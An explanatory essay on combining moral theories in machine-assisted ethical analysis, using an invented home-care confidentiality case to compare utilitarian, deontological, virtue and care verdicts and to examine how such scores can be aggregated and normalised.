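# Combining moral theories in machine-assisted ethical analysis, and explaining the result

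## What an ethical analysis through several moral theories is

An ethical analysis through several moral theories assesses one decision separately under two or more theories of what makes actions right, then combines the assessments or reports them side by side. Students and managers do this with pen and paper, researchers have written programs that do it, and language models will now attempt it on request. Most analyses use theories chosen from utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and care ethics, and most give the reasons for each assessment as well as the result.

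A theory used this way is called a lens, a common term in ethics teaching. *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, a well-known checklist from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University in California, includes six lenses: the four above (with deontology called "rights"), justice, and the common good. A lens's assessment is called its verdict. A verdict may be a score, a ranking, or only a division of the options into permitted and forbidden, and much of the difficulty in combining theories starts with these differences.

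### The four lenses

A utilitarian judges options by their consequences, asking which will do the most good and the least harm, counting everyone affected. They score each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. With these scores, a utilitarian can tell how much better one option is than another, and doesn't need to rule out any kind of act beforehand.

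A deontologist judges the act itself, asking whether it breaks a rule that binds the person acting or violates someone's rights, such as the right to privacy or to the truth. The verdict is usually "permitted", "required" or "forbidden", and a good result does not make a forbidden act permissible. Intentions can matter too. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems with some moral theory built in, gives an example. John intends to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work, but he is misinformed and so tells her the truth. A follower of Kant will call that wrong, even though Sally gets to work sooner.

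The virtue lens evaluates the character of whoever performs an act, rather than the act itself. The question in the Markkula checklist is "What kind of person will I become if I do this?" The answers are words like honest, cowardly or generous, which are often enough to rank the options but seldom give anything more precise. The question is hard to apply to a machine, which may have little or no character. One alternative is to ask what a good person in the same role would do.

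The care lens focuses on relationships and on who depends on whom. Someone using it asks which option takes proper account of the ties, needs and feelings of the particular people involved. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the philosopher Virginia Held, care ethicists think emotion helps people find out what morality requires, and that actual relationships can rightly take precedence over strict impartiality. A utilitarian, who counts everyone's good equally, would resist the last claim. The theory is much younger than the other three. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces its emergence mostly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings in the mid-1980s, who both accused the older theories of male bias. A care verdict tends to be an account of what each person needs, with a loose ranking.

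Moral theories often reach the same verdict for different reasons, in which case the analysis doesn't need a method for combining verdicts. Tolmeijer and colleagues imagine a woman on the subway who steps in when teenagers harass an elderly man. A consequentialist (utilitarians are one kind) approves because she spares him pain that outweighs the teenagers' fun, a deontologist because there is a duty to help people in distress, and a virtue ethicist because she shows courage and benevolence.

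### A case in which they disagree

The following case is invented. A home-care service runs an AI system that its patients can talk to. One patient, who has full decision-making capacity, tells the system that he has stopped taking his heart medicine, and asks that his daughter, who looks after him, not be told. Three options are open:

- A: tell the daughter today.
- B: keep the secret and do nothing more.
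- C: keep the secret and send the nurse who already treats him to talk with him.

His request concerns only his daughter, so involving the nurse does not go against it. A real service would also have to obey confidentiality law, but the example leaves the law out so that the answer depends only on the moral theories.

A utilitarian leans towards A, because going without the medicine may put the patient in serious danger and the daughter is well placed to act at once. A patient who learns that the service passed on his secret may tell it nothing next time, but the utilitarian thinks the danger outweighs that risk. C comes second, because a talk with the nurse may not work, and B comes last.

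For a deontologist, A is forbidden. The information is the patient's, he is competent to make his own decisions about treatment, and he asked for the information to stay private. B and C are both permitted, because he remains free to refuse after hearing the nurse out.

A virtue ethicist asks how a trustworthy and kind professional would behave. Telling the daughter looks disloyal. Doing nothing is loyal, but an outsider could hardly distinguish it from indifference. The virtue ethicist therefore chooses C, because it combines discretion with concern.

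The care ethicist also chooses C, but for different reasons. The daughter looks after him every day and will live with the consequences if he collapses, so the care ethicist objects more strongly than the deontologist to keeping this from her. But telling her without his agreement could damage the relationship he relies on. A nurse who knows him might find out why he stopped and help him tell his daughter himself.

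So C is acceptable under three of the theories but is not the best option under the fourth. A utilitarian would object to choosing C by majority, because a life may depend on the choice between A and C, and counting theories leaves that out. Whether this objection is right depends partly on why we consult four theories.

### Two reasons for consulting more than one theory

One reason to analyse a case through several moral theories is moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral theory is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a pleasant meal, or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money could do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she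 is obliged to give it away. She can't wait for philosophers to settle the matter, because they are unlikely to do so soon and she has to do something with the money now.

MacAskill and colleagues describe such a decision with two quantities. The first is the person's credence in each theory, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses confidence that the theory is right. The second is each option's choiceworthiness according to each theory, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Some theories don't supply enough information to express choiceworthiness as a number. MacAskill and colleagues also argue that choosing well involves more than finding the true theory. Suppose one option is wrong and another is permissible according to every theory Alice takes seriously. If she picks the first, she has chosen badly, even if it is right according to a theory she never considered and that theory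 is true. So there must be standards for choosing well under moral uncertainty, though what those standards are is much more contentious.

The other reason is value pluralism, the view that there are several basic moral values and that none of them reduces to the others. A pluralist may be quite sure that confidentiality and preventing harm both matter, and that neither is a form of the other. The classic example is W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that we have several prima facie duties, meaning duties that bind unless a stronger one conflicts with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out that pluralism is not relativism, because a pluralist does not think that all value systems are equally true.

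Regret gives a good deal of support to pluralism, the view that there is more than one ultimate value. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that a person can make the right choice and still reasonably regret the option she turned down. This would be odd if there were only one kind of value, because she would be regretting that she chose more of it over less. The regret makes sense if the rejected option had a different kind of value. But monists, who believe in a single ultimate value, can explain much more easily how options compare. Pluralists still have to explain this, and an analysis that weighs privacy against safety must include that explanation.

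Pluralism does not by itself imply the four lenses, however. It is a view about values, and someone can be a pluralist within any one of the theories. A utilitarian, for example, may hold that well-being consists of several irreducible goods. A pluralist also cannot accept all four theories as they stand, because utilitarianism in its full form leaves no room for a duty of confidentiality that holds even when breaking it would do more good. But a pluralist can treat each lens as a way of noticing one kind of consideration. Kwan, McLean and Raicu come close to this in *Introduction to “A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making”* when they call the Markkula lenses complementary and explain that users do not have to choose among them.

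A designer who skips this distinction will have trouble explaining what the weights in a system mean. On the uncertainty reading, the weight on the deontological verdict in the patient's case is a credence, so it should stay the same from case to case and change only when somebody finds a good argument for or against deontology. On the pluralist reading, it measures how much confidentiality matters in this case, and it can differ between a secret about heart medicine and a secret about a birthday present. The readings also differ on what concerns remain after a decision. If the service chooses C, a pluralist may think that the daughter still has a legitimate complaint and that the service owes her something, perhaps more support. Someone who was merely uncertain would worry about whether C was right at all.

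Both can be true of the same person, since one of the theories she has some credence in may itself be pluralist. When a group makes the decision, the number attached to a theory may stand for the share of the group that supports it, even if no member is in doubt.

### Deciding, advising and describing

A system that performs the analysis may decide, advise or describe. If the home-care system decides, it messages the daughter, books the nurse or stays silent, and no human checks first. If it advises, it recommends C to the manager on duty, who may disagree. If it describes, it reports where the theories conflict without recommending an option.

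Only a system that decides strictly needs an aggregation rule (a procedure for turning several verdicts into one choice) that gives an answer every time. A system that advises can report a near-tie. A system that describes needs no such rule, and some philosophers think that an honest analysis of a hard case should often stop at description. Kwan and colleagues write that the Markkula framework is "not an ethics algorithm; there is no such thing", and they leave the user to balance conflicting considerations. Anyone who builds a system that decides assumes that they are wrong, at least within some narrow domain.

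Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that declining to act is also a moral choice, in reply to proposals like forbidding machines to decide whenever the theories disagree. In the patient's case, declining to act is option B, so a system that waits for a human to look at the file carries out B in the meantime.

### Where the practice comes from

The oldest form of this analysis is the checklist used in classrooms and professions. In Boise State University's *How can you combine these frameworks in a decision-making process?*, a chapter of a business ethics textbook, students gather the facts, reach a conclusion with one framework, then another, and compare the results. If the conclusions differ, they look first for mistakes, then for the source of the disagreement, and then for a solution that draws on both.

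One of the exercises shows why a second framework is useful. A company could alter a blood pressure medicine that a million people take. Each person would save $2 a month but face a 1 in 10,000 chance over the year of a serious condition costing $150,000 in bills and suffering. Over one year, the savings would total $24 million and the expected harm $15 million. Subtracting $500,000 for development and marketing leaves a net benefit of $8.5 million. A student who then applies the rights lens will ask whether the hundred or so people who fall ill ever agreed to the risk, which the calculation doesn't consider.

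The selection of lenses has changed over time. *Making an Ethical Decision* (2009), from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, ended its list of questions with one about virtue. By the November 2021 revision, the list also included a question about care.

Machine ethics, the attempt to build moral considerations into the behaviour of machines, began more simply. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) recall that they first programmed a single theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most net pleasure. For each person affected, the program multiplied the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure by its duration and its probability, then added up the results. They then turned to Ross's theory, which has several duties, and faced the problem he had left open of what to do when those duties conflict.

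*MedEthEx* (Anderson et al.) describes a program that advises health workers using Beauchamp and Childress's principles of biomedical ethics, and that learns from examples how to balance them. The program dealt with one kind of dilemma, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. It took in scores for each action, from −2 to +2, on three duties (to respect autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good). From four solved cases it extracted a rule that gave the expected answer in the other 14 cases possible under this scheme. According to the rule, a worker should challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to either some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

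The result is modest, since it covers only 18 possible cases and two actions and uses an assumed consensus among ethicists as the answer key. But the rule is relevant to the invented patient. To be "fully autonomous," he would need not only capacity but also an understanding of what stopping the medicine is likely to do, and freedom from outside pressure and from things like pain or irrational fear. Nobody has yet asked him why he stopped, and the rule cannot be applied until somebody does, which is some reason to send the nurse.

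The programs of this period served different purposes. Susan Leigh Anderson (2007), in *Asimov’s “three laws of robotics” and machine metaethics*, argued for starting with advisors, because an advisor, unlike an autonomous ethical machine, can be built without first settling the machine's moral status. In a note, she contrasts her group's work with a program by Bruce McLaren that informed users of the ethical dimensions of a dilemma but reached no decision. Later designers also built hybrids that use two or more types of theory. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that some hybrids have a fixed hierarchy, for instance applying rules first and utility only when the rules conflict, while others give no theory priority. For hybrids without a hierarchy, they list how to combine the theories' results as an open problem.

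Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, imagine software that gathers facts, ranks the options by how well they comply with the user's own moral principles, and recommends one. Few people could state their principles on demand, so the software would ask questions and work out a set of rules from the answers. It would use expected utility alone for a strict utilitarian, but weigh it alongside religious or other criteria for a user who also values those. The advice is therefore conditional on the user's principles. Because the weights record what the user already values, someone with poor values would get advice that consistently serves those values.

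In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) had the related aim of using AI to counter the ignorance, confusion and bias that distort human moral judgement. Their test case was allocating kidneys for transplant, where a list of competing considerations is not enough because somebody has to choose who receives a kidney.

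## Choosing the theories and getting a verdict from each

An analyst has to choose the theories before applying them, but the choice is easier to judge after seeing what applying a theory involves. The four theories require quite different facts about the home-care patient, and two of them, virtue ethics and care ethics, are hard to turn into a procedure.

### The utilitarian verdict: estimating outcomes

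A utilitarian needs a probability and a value for each possible outcome of each option. Suppose the service estimates that the patient's chance of collapsing this month is 30% if nobody acts (B), 26% if the nurse visits (C) and 5% if his daughter knows (A). It counts a collapse as a loss of 100 and the trust it would lose by telling the daughter as a loss of 5. The expected values are then −30 for B, −26 for C and −10 for A. Subtracting B's value from each and halving the results to fit a scale from 0 to 10 gives scores of 10 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. The rest of the example uses these utilitarian scores.

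All of these inputs are open to dispute, including how far ahead to look. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes the full calculation as a network. Each point is someone who matters morally, and a link joins two points when the state of one can affect the other. The value of a course of action is the total welfare in the network over all future time, with later moments counting for less. Nobody can compute that, so decision-makers group people together and stop after some number of steps. Kanwal and colleagues call the number of points and links the "breadth" of an analysis, and the number of steps its "depth".

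Looking further ahead can by itself change the answer in the patient's case. Most of the harm from lost trust comes later, when he hides his next symptom. If looking further ahead raises the estimate of that harm from 5 to 25 and nothing else changes, A's score drops to −30, level with B's, and C becomes the best option.

The unit used to measure utility also matters. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention quality-adjusted life years, a standard measure in health economics, and warn that a different measure can give a different result. They also doubt that adding up everyone's utility is always appropriate, even when each consequence has a number.

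### The deontological verdict: testing against duties

A deontologist needs to know what kind of act each option is, which duties or rights it touches, and often what the person acting intends. The simplest program would check each option against a list of duties. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that, in practice, rules can conflict, and a strict rule can grow extremely long because it needs an amendment for every exception. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives the example of a program that bans causing harm without exception and so would condemn a surgeon for cutting into a willing patient.

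Olson programs a test instead of a list. Kant held that you should act only on a maxim you could will as a universal law, where a maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". In Olson's example, Karli needs money to travel and considers borrowing it from her friend Jan with a false promise to repay it. The program generalises her maxim to a world where everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody, then checks whether the action would still achieve its purpose. It would not, because Jan would no longer believe such a promise, so Karli may not act on the maxim.

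Philosophers disagree about what counts as failing this test. On one reading, an action fails only if it would become inconceivable once everyone did it, as promising would if everybody promised falsely. But murder stays conceivable however many people commit it. Olson therefore adopts the reading defended by Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, on which an action fails if it would stop working as a means once everyone did it. Murder for money fails because everyone else who wanted the money would murder you for it.

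This means the programmer does not have to list forbidden acts. The program still needs the agent's purpose and a fair amount of causal knowledge, such as the fact that people stop believing promises if nobody keeps them.

For option A, the maxim might be "I will pass on a patient's secret in order to protect his health". If every service did this, patients would stop confiding, services would soon have little to pass on, and the practice would no longer protect anyone, so A fails. But a more specific maxim, about telling a family carer when a patient has stopped taking heart medicine, might well pass, since most patients could go on confiding about everything else. Olson leaves conditions out of the maxim because people could tailor them to get the answer they want. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the test ignores the circumstances that hard cases usually depend on. *Automated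 Kantian Ethics* (2022) implemented the same Kantian formula in Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking proofs. It defends Kant's ethics as the most natural theory to automate, without claiming that it is the best one.

The deontological scores are 0 for A, 10 for B and 4 for C. A test that only permits or forbids gives no reason to put B above C, since it permits both. C's lower score reflects a further judgement that the nurse would be visiting because of something the patient told the system in confidence, and that her visit would put some pressure on a decision that is his to make. A deontologist who thought the pressure trivial would score C much closer to 10.

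### The virtue verdict: what an action expresses or cultivates

A virtue ethicist needs to know what the act would express about whoever is acting, and what habit it would build if the service did the same every time. Behaviour alone doesn't show this, since silence out of respect looks the same as silence out of indifference. Tolmeijer and colleagues make the general point that nobody can tell whether a machine or a person is virtuous from a series of actions without knowing the reasons behind them. The case doesn't say why the service would do nothing, so B gets a middling 4. C gets 10 and A gets 0.

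None of the 48 systems in their survey relied on virtue ethics alone. They suggest that the best way to build one may be to have the machine imitate a virtuous person, but then somebody has to choose the role model and decide which virtues matter most. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) holds that virtue ethics ought to be imprecise and uncodifiable. It also argues that imitation has a drawback, because a virtuous person acts consistently and appropriately in many situations, and programs that learn only from examples and habit lose this consistency.

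More practically, *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that systems learning from rewards should keep a separate objective for each virtue instead of combining them all into one number. For the patient, B might then score high on discretion and low on kindness. A manager would at least see the scores behind the 4, though someone would still have to decide how much kindness should count.

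One view in the survey is that every virtue has a matching principle, so a programmer can replace "be honest" with "do not lie". The principle is much easier to implement, but an analyst who uses it in place of the virtue has applied something very like deontology twice, and the second verdict adds little.

### The care verdict: tracing dependence and responsibility

A care ethicist needs to know who depends on whom, for what, and what would happen to each of them if the arrangement broke down. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems that behave like people, distinguishes three kinds of vulnerability that are useful here. Inherent vulnerability comes with being human, like the patient's susceptibility to illness. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as isolation, and pathogenic vulnerability arises when an attempt to help makes someone vulnerable or more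 vulnerable. The system would cause pathogenic vulnerability if it won the patient's confidence, passed on what he said, and left him unwilling to confide in anyone.

The map also has to show who is responsible for what. *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a paper on physicians and their AI tools, describes responsibility in care ethics as something people share and cannot achieve alone. So a care ethicist would want to know what the service owes the patient and how he, the daughter, the nurse and the service divide the work of keeping him well.

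Part of this would fit into the network that Kanwal and colleagues describe. Their formula for welfare has terms for pairs as well as for individuals, so damage to the tie between father and daughter could count as a loss in its own right. But it is hard to say where the numbers for those terms would come from. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), on young adults who use chatbots to cope with emotions, reports a view among researchers who bring care ethics into design that ethical judgements depend on relationships and social context and do not reduce to abstract principles or to outcomes for one person. If they are right, numbers that suit this family may be useless for another.

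The care scores are 10 for A, 0 for B and 7 for C. In the first account of the case, the care ethicist chose C because telling the daughter could damage the relationship the patient relies on. These scores reflect the view of a care ethicist who worries more about the daughter, because the daughter is already responsible for him every day and can't do that properly without knowing he has stopped his medicine. Both are recognisable care verdicts, and care ethics doesn't settle which is correct. An analyst who gives A a care score of 10 has therefore made a choice that another competent analyst might not make.

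These are the scores for the whole case:

| Lens | A: tell the daughter | B: keep the secret, do nothing | C: keep the secret, send the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Deontological | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Virtue | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Care | 10 | 0 | 7 |

### MTEST11: eleven theories and a seven-step scale

Two systems from 2026 attempt this for many theories and many cases. *MTEST11*, a technical report by Khan and Prithula of Kent State University, assesses proposals under eleven theories: the four lenses, rights-based ethics, social contract theory, Rawlsian justice (after John Rawls, who judged institutions largely by how they treat the worst off), natural law, environmental ethics, pragmatism and existentialist ethics.

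They represent each theory as two lists of norms, one of things it favours and one of things it opposes, and search in a fixed order:

1. Look for a direct match between the proposal and a norm. A match with a favoured norm gives "direct support" (+3), and a match with an opposed norm gives "directly against" (−3).
2. If there is none, look for something the proposal would lead to that matches a norm. This gives "indirect support" (+2) or "indirectly against" (−2).
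3. If that fails too, look for a match that would hold only under some condition. This gives "conditional support" (+1) or "questionable" (−1).
4. Otherwise the theory is neutral (0).

When several inferences are possible in steps 2 and 3, the analyst takes the shortest chain of reasoning. If chains tie on length (and, in step 3, on the number of conditions), the analyst picks the one with the same tone as the proposal, so ties favor proposals with a positive tone.

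Khan and Prithula apply this to fourteen propositions about AI policy. One is that the AI industry should regulate itself to ensure that AI is used ethically. Rawlsian justice is directly against it because self-regulation is likely to protect powerful companies over vulnerable people. Rights-based ethics is indirectly against it because rights may go unprotected without outside checks and legal remedies. Environmental ethics is also indirectly against it. Deontology, care and social contract theory each get "questionable". Utilitarianism, virtue ethics, natural law and pragmatism give conditional support; the utilitarian condition is that self-regulation must prevent harm and work better than outside enforcement. Existentialist ethics gives indirect support because a company that took the task seriously would be accepting responsibility for itself. The eleven codes sum to −4.

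But the report prints the codes twice, once beside these reasons and once in a summary grid, and the two versions disagree on six of the eleven theories. In the grid, deontology, care and environmental ethics give the proposition conditional support, virtue ethics gives indirect support, and rights-based ethics and social contract theory are directly against it. The grid's codes add up to +1, marginally in favour of self-regulation, whereas the codes beside the reasons come out mildly against it. Khan and Prithula say that their analysis is only one possible interpretation of the theories, and the discrepancy suggests that the interpretation matters more than the seven-step scale implies.

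More fundamentally, the scale records how the analyst found the support, not how strong it is. A proposal that directly matches a minor norm gets +3, while one that would save thousands of lives through a chain of effects gets +2. The scale suits utilitarians especially badly, since they judge everything by its consequences and would hardly ever find a direct match if they followed the steps strictly. Yet the report often records utilitarianism as directly supporting a proposal, for reasons such as preventing harm.

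The steps also don't cover a direct clash within one theory. For example, telling the patient's daughter would match both a duty to protect people from harm and a duty to keep confidences. The report has rules for choosing between competing inferences but not between competing direct matches. Ross left this problem open, and Anderson and Anderson wrote their programs to solve it.

### Whether the list of eleven is complete

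Khan and Prithula claim that no "major, missing, mature, standalone theory remains unaccounted for" in their set. They argue that anything else either falls under a theory on the list, as divine command theory may fall under natural law, or lacks maturity, universality or rigour. In the abstract of their conference paper, *An Analytical Framework for Multi-Theoretic Ethical Stress Test (MTEST)* (2026), they also say that the framework protects users from the blind spots of any single theory.

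The claim about completeness is too strong. The list of eleven omits particularism, the view that no general principle holds across all situations. Particularism is one of the main types in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, where two of the 48 systems relied on it alone and two more combined it with another theory. It would be hard to add to the list, because a particularist would reject the idea of writing a theory down as two fixed lists of norms. Confucian and Buddhist ethics are missing too. Khan and Prithula could place them under virtue ethics, as *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* does when it groups both traditions with Aristotle's. But if a shared emphasis on virtue justifies that grouping, Rawls should be merged with the social contract because both emphasize fairness, and the list deliberately keeps those two apart. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*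 recommends studying ethical systems from other cultures instead of relying only on the three traditional Western families.

No list is likely to pass Khan and Prithula's test, because the number of theories depends on how finely one divides them. It would have been enough to say that the eleven theories are widely taught and cover a broad range of moral views.

### The normative ethics simplex

Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, use a different list and do not claim it is complete. They divide each of three families, consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, into five subtheories. Consequentialism includes act utilitarianism and ethical egoism, and deontology includes Kantian ethics and Ross's duties. They classify care ethics as a form of virtue ethics, alongside the Aristotelian, Stoic, Confucian and Thomistic versions. Many care ethicists would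 object, since they look first at relationships rather than individual character.

Each case gets three numbers, one per family, which add up to 1. The numbers give the case's position in a triangle (a simplex). A case at a corner belongs wholly to one family, and a case at the center belongs equally to all three.

The data consist of 450 cases, 30 for each subtheory. Most of the source material is first-person stories from online discussion forums. With an expert's help, Aijaz and colleagues inferred which subtheory each story illustrates. When they couldn't find 30 stories for a subtheory, they gave the language model DeepSeek an explanation of the subtheory, a template and some known examples, and had it write more. DeepSeek V3 produced the three family scores, which the researchers treat as the true values. It agreed with human annotators more closely than the alternatives did.

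The classifier takes two sets of inputs. The first contains the family scores, along with measures of how evenly they are spread and how far the top family leads. The second contains the story, which three language-processing models convert into a list of 1,920 numbers, and facts about the case such as the severity of the outcome, the person's intention and the principles upheld or violated. Three standard learning methods (a random forest, XGBoost and a support vector machine) each make a prediction from both sets, and a fourth model learns how to combine their predictions into one of the 15 subtheories.

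The combined system picked the labelled subtheory 88.89% of the time, against about 7% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 85.56% without the family scores and to 77.78% with only the text. Aijaz and colleagues take this as evidence that the ethical structure contributes something the wording alone does not. All the reported accuracies are multiples of one ninetieth, so the test set probably had 90 cases. In that case, removing the family scores lowered the number of correct answers by three, which could easily be luck. The ten-case drop with only the text is less likely to be.

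The synthetic cases are a bigger worry. A story that a model writes to illustrate divine command theory is likely to contain the theory's most obvious signs, and a classifier can learn those signs without learning much ethics. DeepSeek also supplied the family scores that the classifier uses as input. Aijaz and colleagues don't report how many cases were synthetic, so it's hard to know how close to 88.89% the classifier would score on stories written by people. They acknowledge that the benchmark is small and unlike real-world data, and that the generated scores could be biased.

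Even a perfectly accurate system would not produce a verdict, because it predicts which theory best fits a case and the reasoning in it, not what that theory recommends. Given the patient's story, it might return "rights-based deontology". The manager would learn that the story is largely about rights, but would still have to work out whether anyone may tell the daughter. In the researchers' own example, someone may withhold information to minimise harm, to follow an institution's rules or to protect a vulnerable person. The classifier is meant to distinguish these rationales, but all three support withholding the information.

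Because the three numbers must add up to 1, a case also falls in the middle of the triangle both when every theory gives a strong verdict that conflicts with the others and when no theory gives much guidance. The patient's case is plainly the first kind, but its position wouldn't show that. The spread across theories also isn't a fixed property of a case. By adjusting one setting after training, the researchers cut the classifier's average entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its predictions, from 1.66 to 0.61.

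The system could help choose which theories to apply. A service with thousands of cases might use it to find those in which care or rights deserve closer attention. But the classifier's confidence in its top choice exceeded 70% for only about 15% of cases, so if the service sent the rest to a person, people would still review about 85% of them.

### When one theory counts twice

The simplest way to combine the scores in the patient's case is to average them. This assumes that a 10 from a utilitarian means as much as a 10 from a deontologist, which is disputed. If we grant that for now, C has the highest average at 5.75, against 5.0 for A and 3.5 for B.

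Now suppose that the designer lists utilitarianism as two subtheories, act and preference utilitarianism, as Aijaz and colleagues do, and that both give the same scores. Nothing about the patient has changed and nobody has made a new argument, but A now wins by 6.0 to 5.0. Other ways of drawing up the list have effects of their own:

| List of theories | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
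| Four lenses | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.75 | C |
| Utilitarianism listed twice | 6.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 | A |
| Care listed twice | 6.0 | 2.8 | 6.0 | Tie |
| Care averaged into virtue ethics, three families | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.83 | A |

The last row uses the three families from the simplex. Care and virtue share one family, so each counts for half as much as before, which is enough for the result to favor sending the message to the daughter.

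Duplication also happens in practice. In the MTEST11 summary grid, utilitarianism and pragmatism have the same code on all fourteen propositions, and so do rights-based ethics and social contract theory. Adding up the columns therefore counts two patterns of judgement twice. Khan and Prithula defend overlap as a form of triangulation. This is partly right, since agreement between theories can be good evidence when the theories reach it independently. Act and preference utilitarianism are not independent in this way, because both assume that only consequences matter and both are mistaken if that assumption is wrong.

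The usual fix is to give each family one share and divide it among its members. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in utilitarianism would put 0.125 on each version, and the average goes back to 5.75 for C and 5.0 for A. This works well for obvious duplicates, but it doesn't settle whether care is a family or a member of one, and the table shows that whether the patient's secret is kept can depend on the answer. A designer should at least settle the list and the shares before seeing any scores, because anyone who has seen the scores can choose a respectable list that gives the result they prefer.

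## Putting the verdicts on a common scale

Averaging the scores assumed that a utilitarian 10 and a deontological 10 are equal amounts, but nothing in the patient's case shows that they are. A's utilitarian 10 came from an expected loss of 10, compared with 30 for doing nothing. If the patient had stopped taking a vitamin pill instead of his heart medicine, and every loss had been a hundredth as large, fitting the results to a scale from 0 to 10 would still have given A a 10 and B a 0. B's deontological 10 likewise means only that a deontologist likes B best of the three options.

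### What kind of number a verdict is

Even within one theory, a score may carry less information than it appears to.

| Verdict | What it contains | Arithmetic that makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted or forbidden | Which of two groups an option belongs to | Counting the options in each group |
| Ranking | The order of the options | Comparing positions, but not the gaps between them |
| Interval scale | The order and the relative sizes of the gaps | Averaging, and comparing one gap with another |
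| Ratio scale | All of this and a true zero | Also "twice as good" |

A virtue ethicist who only ranks the options puts C first, B second and A last. The scores of 10, 4 and 0 fit that ranking, but so do 10, 9 and 0, which would raise B's average over the four lenses from 3.5 to 4.75 without changing her ranking. Temperature in Celsius, by contrast, is an interval scale. The step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°, but 20° isn't twice as hot as 10°.

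Philosophers usually get interval scores by asking how a theory ranks gambles. The care ethicist's 7 for C, between 10 for A and 0 for B, means that sending the nurse is exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. MacAskill and colleagues explain that if a theory ranks all such gambles consistently enough, the rankings fix its scores except for the zero and the size of the unit. You can therefore multiply all the scores by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing the theory they express. The constant is harmless because it adds the same amount to every option, but the multiplier causes a problem when theories are combined.

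### Whether a common unit exists

Multiplying the utilitarian scores by 100 gives 1,000, 0 and 200. These scores represent the same theory, but A now easily has the highest four-way average, whatever scores from 0 to 10 the other three lenses give. If a theory is only a ranking of options and gambles, no fact settles which multiplier is right. MacAskill and colleagues list several philosophers, including James Hudson and Edward Gracely, who conclude that value is never comparable across theories. John Broome thinks it almost never is.

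This argument seems to prove too much. If two utilitarians agree about everything that concerns humans, but only one also counts animals, then saving a human life surely matters equally on both views. People also say, apparently sensibly, that one friend considers adultery a minor wrong while another considers it an abomination.

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested building a unit from shared cases. You find two options whose difference in value is the same under both theories, then measure all other differences against it. But it is hard to know when the difference is the same. Sepielli's test was whether the theories agree on the ratios of the differences in value among three options, and MacAskill and colleagues show that this test contradicts itself.

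Their example compares a utilitarian, who adds up years of life, with a prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. The prioritarian does this by taking the square root of each person's years. Annie and Betty are 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Both theories imply that saving both women is twice as good as saving one. Saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If the women are 64, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals roughly 17 utilitarian units (18 in the book, because of rounding). Sepielli has since abandoned the proposal.

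The home-care case has the same difficulty in a simpler form. A utilitarian and a deontologist would both rather the service answered a patient's call than ignored it, but we can't tell from this whether their preferences are equally strong.

Others look for a universal scale outside the theories. Jacob Ross would infer the exchange rate between theories from what is sensible to do under moral uncertainty. This seems backwards, since people generally judge how much is at stake before deciding what is sensible. Sepielli proposed using the decision-maker's readiness to blame as the scale, but a wrong is no less serious because the person judging it is forgiving.

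MacAskill and colleagues defend a scale of their own, treating choiceworthiness as a property that options have in some amount, as objects have mass. We can imagine a world in which everything has twice its actual mass, and they think two theories can likewise rank all options identically while everything matters more on one of them. For example, Sophie used to value her family's welfare above that of strangers and now values everyone's equally. She may have lowered her family to the level of strangers or raised strangers to the level of her family. She ranks options the same way in either case, but if she raised strangers, she thinks there is much more to gain or lose.

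The account explains what would make a comparison true, but it assumes that moral properties really exist. It is much less useful for finding out which comparisons are true. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using intuition and argument to divide credence among versions of a theory that differ in their stakes. A designer who needs an exchange rate between broken confidences and collapses would still have to choose one by judgement.

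### Range and variance normalisation

Statistical normalisation avoids the question by rescaling each theory according to the spread of its own scores. Ted Lockhart proposed the best-known version, which treats all theories' best options as equally good and their worst options as equally bad. He compared this to an election, in which each qualified voter gets an equal vote regardless of how strongly they feel. Sepielli objected that the choice of best and worst is arbitrary, and that we owe fairness to people, not to theories.

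MacAskill and colleagues accept the fairness objection if Lockhart meant to describe how theories really compare. But they think giving theories equal influence is still a reasonable aim when no true comparison exists and somebody has to decide. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* adds that even if a true comparison exists, a decision-maker might rescale the theories to stop one with enormous stakes from settling everything.

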